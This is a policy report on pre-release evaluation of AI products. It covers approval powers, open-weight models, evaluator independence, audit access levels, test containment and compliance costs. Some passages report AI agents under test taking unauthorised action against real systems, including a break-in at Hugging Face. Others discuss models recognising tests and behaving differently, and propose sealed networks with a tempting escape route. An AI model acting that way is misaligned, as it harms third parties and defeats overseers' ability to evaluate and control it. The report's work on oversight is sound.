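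The practical danger is that officials could use their power over releases to influence what models say. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that when a developer needs the government's permission to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions, including about what a model may say. China's tests for chatbots give the most weight to political content. Conner adds that, under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, or hold back a model while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

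Both warnings are plausible. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. This does not show that the export controls were retaliation, and Conner accepts that they may have been legitimate. But an authority cannot prove that it acted fairly if it publishes neither its standard nor its evidence.

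A law could reduce the danger by limiting the authority to named abilities, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and forbidding it to consider lawful opinions. It could also set a deadline and allow a quick appeal. The US Supreme Court imposed similar conditions on film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it required the censor to go to court promptly and to carry the burden of proof. Conner wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

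These protections would work badly if all the evidence were classified. A judge can read secret documents, but rival developers could not learn from the decision what they have to do. The authority could publish the types of test and the general pass marks while keeping the individual tasks secret.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the numbers that make the model work, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Users can remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the model back, so an export-control order like the one against Fable 5 would be useless a day after release. The case for checking before release is therefore strongest for these models, and testers should assume that attackers will remove the safeguards.

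A national approval system is also easiest to avoid for the most capable models. On 17 July 2026, 38 days after Fable 5 first came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC reported that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat the American models on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called this "concerning" and argued that other countries won't follow American rules if America slows itself down. A six-month approval process might hold back only the developers that obey it.

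Kimi K3's results measure general performance rather than skill at hacking, so they do not prove that it was as dangerous as an unprotected Mythos. But if a comparable open model will soon be available anyway, blocking a domestic one gains only time, though that time can be valuable. If a bank can repair its most serious weaknesses in a month, a month's delay prevents attacks that would have exploited them. The benefit depends on defenders using the delay, so giving them early access to the model may protect people better than a longer review.

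A rival's release also complicates the choice of standard. If regulators consider only what a model adds to attackers' existing capabilities, each new open model makes the next one easier to approve, and the permitted level of danger can keep rising. If they use a fixed limit, they may forbid a model at home that anyone can download from abroad. Regulators could partly avoid this by applying the limit to every company that sells access to a model in their market, wherever its developer is based, but they could not stop a criminal from downloading a copy.

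### Danger inside the laboratory

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that a model can do damage before its release. A developer may also use a new model internally for months to write software and do research before releasing it. During that time, thieves could steal the model, or the model could act against its developer's instructions while connected to valuable systems.

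In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. Existing laws meet a small part of this request. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under the European code, developers should manage risks during development as well as at release. Carnegie's researchers see AI that fully automates AI research as the next problem. With such AI, three months could be a long time to wait for a summary.

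Salvador's proposal to require approval before training would apply even earlier. The model would not exist yet, so the authority could examine only the developer's security, testing plans and record of containing earlier models. This would be closer to licensing an airline than to approving an aircraft. Approval before training would also give officials more influence over research and more secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service warned that even the voluntary preview could make federal computers a target, because they would hold sensitive details of the most capable models.

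A narrower rule would let developers train models freely but require an outside check before they give a new model access to the internet, the company's main systems or the tools used to build the next model. Evaluators could put the trained model in a sealed network with fake passwords and a tempting route out, and see whether it takes it. A clean result would be limited evidence, since some models recognise tests, so the developer would also need to show that it could detect an escape and shut the model down. The check might delay internal work by days or weeks. It would apply at the point where the July agents became dangerous, well before the developer had a product to sell.

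## Who could carry out the evaluations?

Every check before sale needs someone to run the tests and someone to judge the results. The home-care assistant's provider could do both itself, hire a laboratory, or hand the product to government testers. The choice depends on the evaluator's independence (whether it loses anything by reporting a failure), skill (whether it knows how to find faults), access (how much of the product it may examine), capacity (how many products it can handle), and accountability (what happens to it if it gets a result wrong). The table gives a rough comparison.

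| Evaluator | Independence | Skill | Access | Capacity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | None | Knows the product best | Complete | Grows with the market | Liable for the product |
| Notified bodies and accredited laboratories | Moderate, because the provider pays | Strong in product safety, newer to AI | Wide, under law or contract | Short in Europe | Can lose their status |
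| Regulators with their own testers | High from firms, lower from politicians | Uneven | Can demand it | Small | Courts and legislators |
| Government AI institutes | High from firms, lower from politicians | Strong on frontier models | What developers agree to | Small | Ministers |
| Publicly funded research centres | High from firms, low from their government sponsor | Strong in security | What the sponsor arranges | Limited | The sponsor |
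| Private auditors | Moderate, because the developer usually pays | Strong in a few organisations | What the contract allows | Small, but could grow | Contracts and reputation |

### What governments ask for now

Most governments that ask for AI tests let providers run them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in places that matter to AI policy but host no frontier developer, such as the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, 136 in total. Of these, 90 (66%) provide for self-assessment and 30 (22%) allow evaluation by an independent third party. Some allow either, so they count towards both figures.

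Most provisions specify a kind of test but not what result would be a failure, so a provider required to do "safety testing" can often choose both the test and the pass mark. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and two of those, in the EU and South Korea, require the company that built the model to evaluate it.

When governments do want outside evaluators, they tend to use ones from other fields. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells licensed financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Banks have long checked other suppliers in the same way.

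The survey counts written provisions rather than actual tests, so a country with one long guidance document can have a higher count than a country with one strict law. The wording of a provision also doesn't always show how binding it is. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The figures are therefore good evidence that governments rarely write independent testing into their rules, but weaker evidence about who does the testing in practice.

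### Cars that their makers certify

Self-assessment can work for dangerous products. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without the safety regulator's approval. The regulator later buys and tests some of the cars, and can order a recall. In the EU, an authority has to approve each type of car before sale, usually after an independent technical service has tested it.

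Comparing death rates does not show which system is better. The number of road deaths per person is more than twice as high in America as in Europe, but Americans also drive more, and their roads, vehicles and driving habits differ. Cars have become much safer over the decades under both systems.

American carmakers certify their own cars, but the law requires safety standards to be objective, so the regulator can check their claims by repeating a crash test and comparing the result with a published limit. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, so an official who repeated a provider's test would have no limit to compare the result with.

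Outside approval can also fail, because a product may behave differently during a test. In 2015 American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. European authorities had approved the cars, and the American environmental regulator had certified their emissions before sale. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Some AI models recognise tests too, so an independent laboratory could make the same mistake unless someone also checks the product in ordinary use.

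### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make certification decisions on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know how much it had changed. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

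*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the crashes that self-certification and delegated audits create dangerous conflicts of interest. The case supports this conclusion, because a Boeing employee who makes decisions for the FAA still depends on Boeing for a salary. The crashes also show what can happen when an authority delegates so much that it no longer notices when a minor feature has become critical. They do not show that delegation always fails, because the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became far safer.

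An AI regulator could face the same problem. If the home-care assistant's provider tested it as a source of advice and later let it order medicines, someone outside the company should evaluate the ordering tool. The regulator would need to know about the change and employ someone who understood why it mattered.

### When the manufacturer pays the inspector

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a notified body to assess the implants, and PIP hired a German one, TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's design file and audited its quality system. The file described medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial kind and hid it when auditors came. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing.

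The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although it had to act if it saw signs of trouble. French courts disagreed over TÜV Rheinland's liability, and an appeal court in Paris found it negligent in 2021. The EU has since required unannounced audits of manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years.

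PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, the inspector it paid, but a government inspector who read the same file and announced the same visits would probably also have missed the silicone. The case therefore doesn't prove that the payment was to blame. It shows more clearly that an evaluator has to examine the product that customers receive. An AI provider could show a laboratory a careful model and then switch to selling a cheaper one within minutes. The laboratory could guard against this by buying the product anonymously and comparing its answers with those of the version it tested.

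Better evidence about payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists worked with the state regulator to change this for a random selection of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories reduced it. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. But an AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement by collecting a fee from each provider and choosing the laboratory itself.

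Developers can also pay evaluators by giving them access to models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in using credits that OpenAI had paid for. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's work. OpenAI did not get a favourable report in return, but an evaluator that depends on developers for such help has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

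### How accreditation works

A buyer usually can't judge whether a laboratory is competent, so an accreditation body does. Each EU country has one national accreditation body. Its assessors read the laboratory's procedures, watch staff carry out tests, check their qualifications and look for conflicts of interest. The assessors return regularly, and the body can withdraw the accreditation.

Accreditation covers only a listed set of tasks, so a laboratory accredited to test how firmly a teddy bear's eyes are attached has not shown that it can test a chatbot inside the bear.

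Accreditation bodies also use proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine the same sample. For AI, an accreditation body could plant 40 faults in a medicine chatbot and give it to two laboratories. If one found 36 and the other 22, providers could use the scores to choose the more thorough laboratory, but a provider that wanted to get a faulty product approved could choose the less thorough one. An authority would therefore need to set a minimum score. The test would also cover only the faults that the accreditation body thought to plant.

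Accreditation confirms that a laboratory can apply a method properly, but AI testers often have no agreed method to apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

A laboratory that wants to become a notified body must also apply for designation to a notifying authority in its own country, which checks the laboratory's independence, competence and cybersecurity. According to *Notification*, by the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany plans to use the authorities that already designate notified bodies for each kind of product. The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for radio equipment.

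### Europe's shortage of notified bodies

In October 2025, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, told the European Commission that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act. It predicted weak enforcement and late product launches (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

Team-NB gave two main reasons. One was that the Act requires notified bodies to employ specialists, and very detailed rules on qualifications would force them to hire many more. The other was that unclear requirements lead providers to send incomplete applications, which take longer to review. For example, a notified body that can carry out 60 rounds of review a year could assess 60 products if every application were complete and needed one round. If half the applications were incomplete and needed three rounds each, it could assess only 30.

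The association wanted the EU to rely on its members' existing designations and consider compensating them for rising costs. Its members would benefit from both, but they also knew how long designation could take from going through a similar process under the EU's medical device rules.

Governments were also slow to appoint the necessary authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule one week before the August 2025 deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some had still not appointed the authorities that designate notified bodies for medical devices with AI. Laboratories cannot apply for designation until these authorities are in place. It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the AI Act since then.

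The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act let a body that wants designation under both the Act and a product law apply once and go through one assessment, but only if the product law provides for such a procedure. A body that works under several product laws needs only one designation under the AI Act.

The second remedy is to give interim authority to notified bodies that already assess products such as lifts or medical devices. They may assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided their existing designation included a check of their independence and competence. According to the amending regulation's explanatory text, this authority lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. The operative article sets no end date but requires the bodies to apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

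The AI requirements for these products do not apply until 2 August 2028. If the interim authority ends when the explanatory text suggests, a body still waiting for its designation would have to stop about six months before manufacturers need it most. Manufacturers that apply early would avoid the problem.

Interim authority covers only AI in regulated products, so it also does not help the provider of the casino's face-recognition system. That provider has to comply by December 2027 and will need a notified body with a full designation unless harmonised standards are available in time.

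### Officials who do the testing

A regulator with its own testers can demand access and doesn't depend on providers for work. Its weakness is usually a lack of staff. When the EU's AI Office gained its powers over frontier models in August 2026, the unit responsible for using those powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A single developer can have more people than that working on one model. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement.

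Government AI institutes have more specialised skills but less power. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal mandate and relies on developers' consent. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven of the jurisdictions they studied, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

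Developers may share more with an institute that has no power over them, because it cannot punish them, but such an institute also cannot stop a dangerous release.

Brundage and colleagues would leave most frontier audits to private organisations. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that having them do all the auditing would concentrate too much power over AI. Governments would instead set minimum requirements, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, as many countries do with financial auditors.

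Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in who carries out evaluations. But the concern about concentrated power is reasonable. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also ordered the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. Developers that show CAISI a weakness may be unsure which other officials will learn of it.

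### What an outside tester needs to see

Even a skilled evaluator can do little if it sees only what an ordinary customer sees. With this level of access, called black-box access, evaluators can type questions and read answers but cannot look inside the model. Grey-box access includes some internal information, and white-box access includes everything, including the numbers that make the model work. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access.

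Four proposed assurance levels indicate how far readers can trust an audit. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the previous one.

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, and anything the developer hides |
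| 2, moderate | Months | Training and test records, unredacted safety cases, and staff in several departments | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and computing hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat |

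At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding is useful but relies heavily on what the developer says. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests and checks that the model it is testing is the one customers use. An equivalent check on PIP's implants would have revealed that they contained the wrong silicone.

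Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier models and level 2 for the leading developers. They consider METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic one of the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet practical. Level 4 would be strict enough to verify a treaty between rival countries and would require ways to prove what a developer's computers had been doing.

The levels apply to a whole company because a sound result for one model can mislead. An auditor might test a public chatbot thoroughly and never learn that the company's engineers use a version with fewer safeguards. The company might also change a filter the week after the audit, or protect its chatbot well while leaving the model itself easy to steal.

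Testing an ordinary product requires less access. To test the home-care assistant, a laboratory would want the finished product, the order log, the ability to switch off the filters, and direct access to the ordering tool. It would have little reason to inspect the model developer's computers.

Developers have good reasons to limit access, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or the model itself. To reduce these risks, auditors can work on the developer's premises, use computers the developer monitors, and sign confidentiality agreements. But the developer should not be able to watch the tests, or it could train the next model to pass them. Special hardware can keep each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, though only with small systems not in public use.

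If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a developer could get a better report by hiding more.

### Keeping the model inside the test

Testing can be dangerous. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers each reported that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. These organisations had some of the world's most experienced testers, so a new laboratory should not assume it would do better.

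A laboratory that tests capable AI agents needs a network with no internet access, fake accounts and data, people or software to monitor every run, and a reliable way to stop a run. It also has to protect the model from theft. Few private laboratories have such facilities, which is an argument for a government-funded facility that several evaluators can share.

A sealed network makes some tests less realistic. An agent that books travel cannot do its job without websites, and an artificial copy of the internet may make it easier for the agent to recognise that it is being tested. Testers could reduce the danger, though not remove it, by starting in the sealed network and allowing a limited outside connection only after the agent had behaved well.

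### Research centres that the government pays for

The United States already has organisations with secure facilities and no commercial ties to AI developers. Federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using these centres as assessors under the June executive order. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate suitable centres to assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take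 time and money, but the centres already have contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings.

The centres do not rely on developers for funding, so the proposal deals well with independence from developers, but it does less to ensure independence from the government. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already employs them for other work. A centre might hesitate to report that an important client's benchmark was badly designed. Publishing a summary of each assessment would help, as would giving some of the work to centres sponsored by another department.

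The centres specialise in defence and computer security, so they are better suited to testing whether a model can break into a power grid than to judging how an AI toy talks to a lonely child.

### Independent verification organisations

Several American states are trying to create a market for private evaluators. Most of their laws use the term "independent verification organisation" for a private body that a government recognises as competent to assess AI. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, backed a California bill to set up voluntary testing panels. The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described Fathom's plan to try again in California and other states.

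California's governor signed a revised version, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must publish the criteria for designating these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an organisation's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. California is also setting up a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

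SB 813 does not require companies to hire one of these organisations. The main incentive to do so is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI product, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence, although it does not decide the case. An earlier idea was to give participating companies some legal protection, which would have been a stronger incentive but might have left victims of a badly audited product without compensation.

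The company under assessment may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rule prevents a developer from paying only for a pass, but the developer can still hire a more lenient assessor the next year. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, and accounting has had this problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI auditor could easily depend on one of them for half its income.

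Other states have chosen different approaches:

| Place | What legislators have done |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Enacted a law that requires audits of AI developers |
| Virginia | Ordered a study of verification organisations |
| Connecticut | Passed a bill for a voluntary pilot |
| US Congress | Released a draft in which CAISI would license verification organisations |

Illinois has gone furthest by making audits compulsory under SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists among the laws enacted by August. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the profession the law describes does not exist yet. That may change, because companies are more likely to train auditors once developers have to hire them. But if the requirement takes effect before there are enough good auditors, developers will hire whoever is available.

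Virginia avoided this risk by asking a legislative commission to evaluate the idea first, as Fathom (2026) announced. Connecticut's pilot could provide some practical experience, though companies that volunteer for assessment are probably more careful than those that don't.

The congressional draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would give verifiers a continuing role in overseeing frontier models for catastrophic risk. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could go to court. This would combine private expertise with the power to take developers to court, which the government institutes lack. It would also put severe pressure on the verifier's independence, because a verifier that reported a client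 to a prosecutor would risk losing that client. Legislators could reduce that pressure by having CAISI assign verifiers to developers, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories.

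## What does evaluation cost, and can small firms afford it?

The provider of an AI product usually pays for its evaluation, whoever carries it out. Besides the assessor's fee, the provider must pay for a quality management system, technical documents, test data and the tests themselves. It may wait months for a result, and it pays for some of this again whenever it makes a significant change to the product. Few of these costs depend on how many copies the firm sells, so a company with a hundred customers may pay nearly as much as one with a million.

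### What is on the bill?

| Part of the bill | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | The firm: largely fixed, though bigger firms need more elaborate ones |
| Documentation | Each product |
| Test data | Each product, and each language or group of users it serves |
| Testing | Each product and each round of tests |
| Outside assessor | An audit of the firm, plus a review of each product |
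| Waiting | Each product, for as long as the review lasts |
| Repetition | Each significant change |
| Monitoring and complaints after sale | Sales |

This example uses invented figures to estimate the cost of testing the home-care assistant. If two pharmacists each spend ten minutes working out the right answer to each of 1,000 questions, at €50 an hour, the answer key costs about €16,700. If a pharmacist then needs two minutes to judge whether each reply is dangerous, 3,000 trials with no dangerous replies cost €5,000 to review. Showing that dangerous replies are ten times as rare takes 30,000 such trials, which cost €50,000 to review.

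Waiting for a review can cost more than either. If the provider has ten employees who each cost €6,000 a month, a four-month review costs €240,000 in wages, unless the staff have other useful work.

### The study behind the AI Act

Much of the European debate about costs goes back to one study. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated for the European Commission what it would cost to comply with the planned law. For an average AI system, which they assumed cost €170,000 to develop, meeting the requirements would add €29,277, or about 17%. The largest item was accuracy and robustness, at €10,733. Because firms already do some of this work, the researchers expected the added cost to be about 36% lower by 2025, or roughly €18,700.

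For a firm with no quality management system, proving compliance costs far more than achieving it. The study gives these figures for such a firm with one product and a notified body:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 |
| Setting up a system for managing information security | €30,000 |
| Audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 |
| Training, and documents describing the systems | €4,800 |
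| Documents for the product | €10,000–30,000 |
| Notified body's review of the product | €3,000–7,500 |
| **Total to start** | **€193,000–330,050** |
| **Upkeep each year** | **€71,400** |

Outside assessors account for only about a third of the starting cost. A company that sells hiring software and assesses it under internal control avoids their fees, but on these figures it would still spend about €125,000 to €225,000. Upkeep comes to €357,000 over five years, more than the highest estimate of the starting cost, and most of it is the salary of one full-time employee. A firm that already has a quality management system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and assess one product, and later products would cost even less.

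To estimate the cost for smaller firms, the researchers treated about half of the set-up and audit costs as fixed and let the rest grow with the number of employees. Yearly upkeep was the same for everyone. The first year's cost is then

cost = F + V × (employees ÷ 100)

For a firm starting from nothing, F is between €167,100 and €235,625, and V is between €97,300 and €165,825.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
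|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 |

A firm of ten would pay more than six times as much per employee as a firm of 100. These estimates are rough because they rest largely on one expert's figures for a company of 100 people. They also leave out legal advice, which costs €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the cost of entering the market late. Renda and colleagues estimated the average cost of testing at €10,000, but experts told them this was probably too low because there was no agreed procedure for testing AI.

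The study also estimated that a cheaper route, in which a notified body examines a specimen of the product, would cost €16,800 to €23,000. But interviews suggested that notified bodies seldom examine medical software this way, because nobody can test software exhaustively and a body might be liable for a fault it missed. The final Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, so small firms can't avoid the largest cost by choosing a different procedure.

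### Where did 31 billion euros come from?

In July 2021, Mueller predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and took the underlying numbers from the Commission's study.

CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected two months later in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It suggested that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by the highest estimate of all European spending on AI from 2021 to 2025. But the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. The 17% is also the cost for a firm that doesn't already do any of the required work.

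The study's own yearly totals for Europe from 2021 to 2025 add up to about €2.4 billion for meeting the requirements and €2.0 billion for conformity assessment. Together they come to €4.4 billion, about a seventh of Mueller's figure. The conformity assessment total is probably too high for the law that legislators eventually passed, because the researchers assumed that a notified body would examine every high-risk system. But neither total includes legal fees or the cost of delay.

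CEPS's objection to another of Mueller's figures is weaker. He wrote that a small business could expect costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS called this too high and guessed that he had added a year's upkeep to the top estimate for a new quality management system. He may have, but the study itself gives €401,450 as the upper estimate of first-year costs for a firm with 100 employees and no such system. The mistake is in the press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which applied the figure to a typical small or medium-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. A firm that only deploys a system, such as a shop that buys hiring software, does not need the quality management system that the software's provider needs.

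The Parliament Magazine still used the larger figure after the correction, in an article published once the Act had become law and headlined *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. The article itself cites an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. That matches the 2021 study's upper estimate for meeting the requirements worldwide in 2025, though the association may have reached it another way.

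### What do firms say now?

Nobody can yet measure what the Act's high-risk requirements cost, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission originally estimated a maximum of €10,000 for a company that already follows normal business practice. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the Commission has since accepted that some of its estimates may have been too low. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Union described the burden as "heavier than expected".

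In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected missing standards to raise their costs by at least 80%, while about two-fifths could not give a figure. Only 44 companies took part, and almost half had more than 750 employees. In a separate consultation of small firms, 30% named uncertainty about which rules applied to them as a difficulty, while 12% named a lack of resources. Telling small firms clearly whether their products are high-risk might therefore help more of them than grants would.

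Standards also take time to apply. *Making digital regulation work*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a firm needs 6 to 12 months to implement one technical standard, and the European committee was considering about 35. A large company can assign a team to each standard, but in a firm of ten, the people who write the software would also have to do this work.

### What the FDA charges

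American medical device makers know exactly what the government's part of the bill will be. These are the fees for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*:

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo classification | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |
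| 180-day supplement, for some changes to an approved device | $95,510 | $23,878 |
| Yearly registration | $13,785 | $13,785 |

The definition of a small business is broad for US medical device user fees. Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 MDUFA Fees* (2025) explains that a company could qualify as small in fiscal 2026 with receipts under $100 million, including those of its affiliates. One with receipts under $30 million might also have the fee for its first premarket application waived.

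A small company now pays almost twice as much to register as to have a 510(k) reviewed, because registration has no small-business rate. The FDA can waive the yearly registration fee for a small firm in financial hardship, but not for its first registration. The agency plans to drop the hardship condition for American small businesses from fiscal 2028 and to lower application fees, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

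Fees are also a small part of what a company spends. In the invented study of the nodule marker, 12 radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays twice. At one minute per reading and $200 an hour, their time would cost $80,000, about 11 times the small-business fee for a 510(k). If a company has agreed a change control plan with the FDA, it doesn't pay a new fee for each planned update, but it still has to pay for testing.

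The De Novo fee puts the first firm in a new device category at a disadvantage. A small firm pays $47,755 to open the category, and a large competitor can then use that firm's device as its predicate and pay $28,653. Small businesses made up 81% of De Novo applicants in fiscal 2025, so they often pay to open categories that larger firms can then enter for less.

### The same bill for three firms

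Suppose evaluating one product costs €250,000: €100,000 for the quality management system, €100,000 for test data and testing, €30,000 for documentation and €20,000 for the outside assessor. An authority could cut the cost of testing to €40,000 by publishing a standard test, with questions and a method that every provider uses. It could also waive the assessor's fee for small firms, which would help the first two companies in the table but not the third.

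| | Revenue of €1 million | Revenue of €10 million | Revenue of €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| With the shared test | 19% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| With the fee waiver | 23% | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| With both | 17% | 1.7% | 0.19% |

If the smallest firm keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the full cost of evaluation equals two and a half years' profit. The shared test saves the firm €60,000, three times as much as the waiver does. But every firm saves the same amount from the test, so the smallest still pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest.

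The table exaggerates the large firm's advantage, because a company with revenue of €100 million probably sells more than one product. If it sells ten, it pays for the quality management system once and for everything else ten times, which comes to €1.6 million, or 1.6% of revenue. That isn't far below the 2.5% that the middle firm pays for its only product.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a start-up can afford. A new company with no sales and €5 million from investors would spend 5% of that money on the evaluation. A family business with sales of €1 million and no investors may be unable to pay for it.

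### Do the rules favour large firms?

The arithmetic suggests that they do, but evidence from existing laws is mixed.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. The economist Garrett Johnson and two colleagues tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of the year the overall effect had disappeared, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

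Another group of economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Both studies show that a law can reduce entry even when it applies the same rules to everyone. Neither closely matches pre-market evaluation, though, because the GDPR doesn't require firms to get products tested before sale.

To reassure small firms, Renda and colleagues cited an estimate that GDPR compliance cost £300 to £450 per employee, or €33,000 to €49,500 for a firm of 100. They concluded that the AI rules would not make investment substantially unprofitable. But their own estimate of what those rules would cost a firm of that size without a quality management system is at least five times as high. Survey results on GDPR costs also vary widely. In one survey, about half of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and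 €50,000, while in another, 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000.

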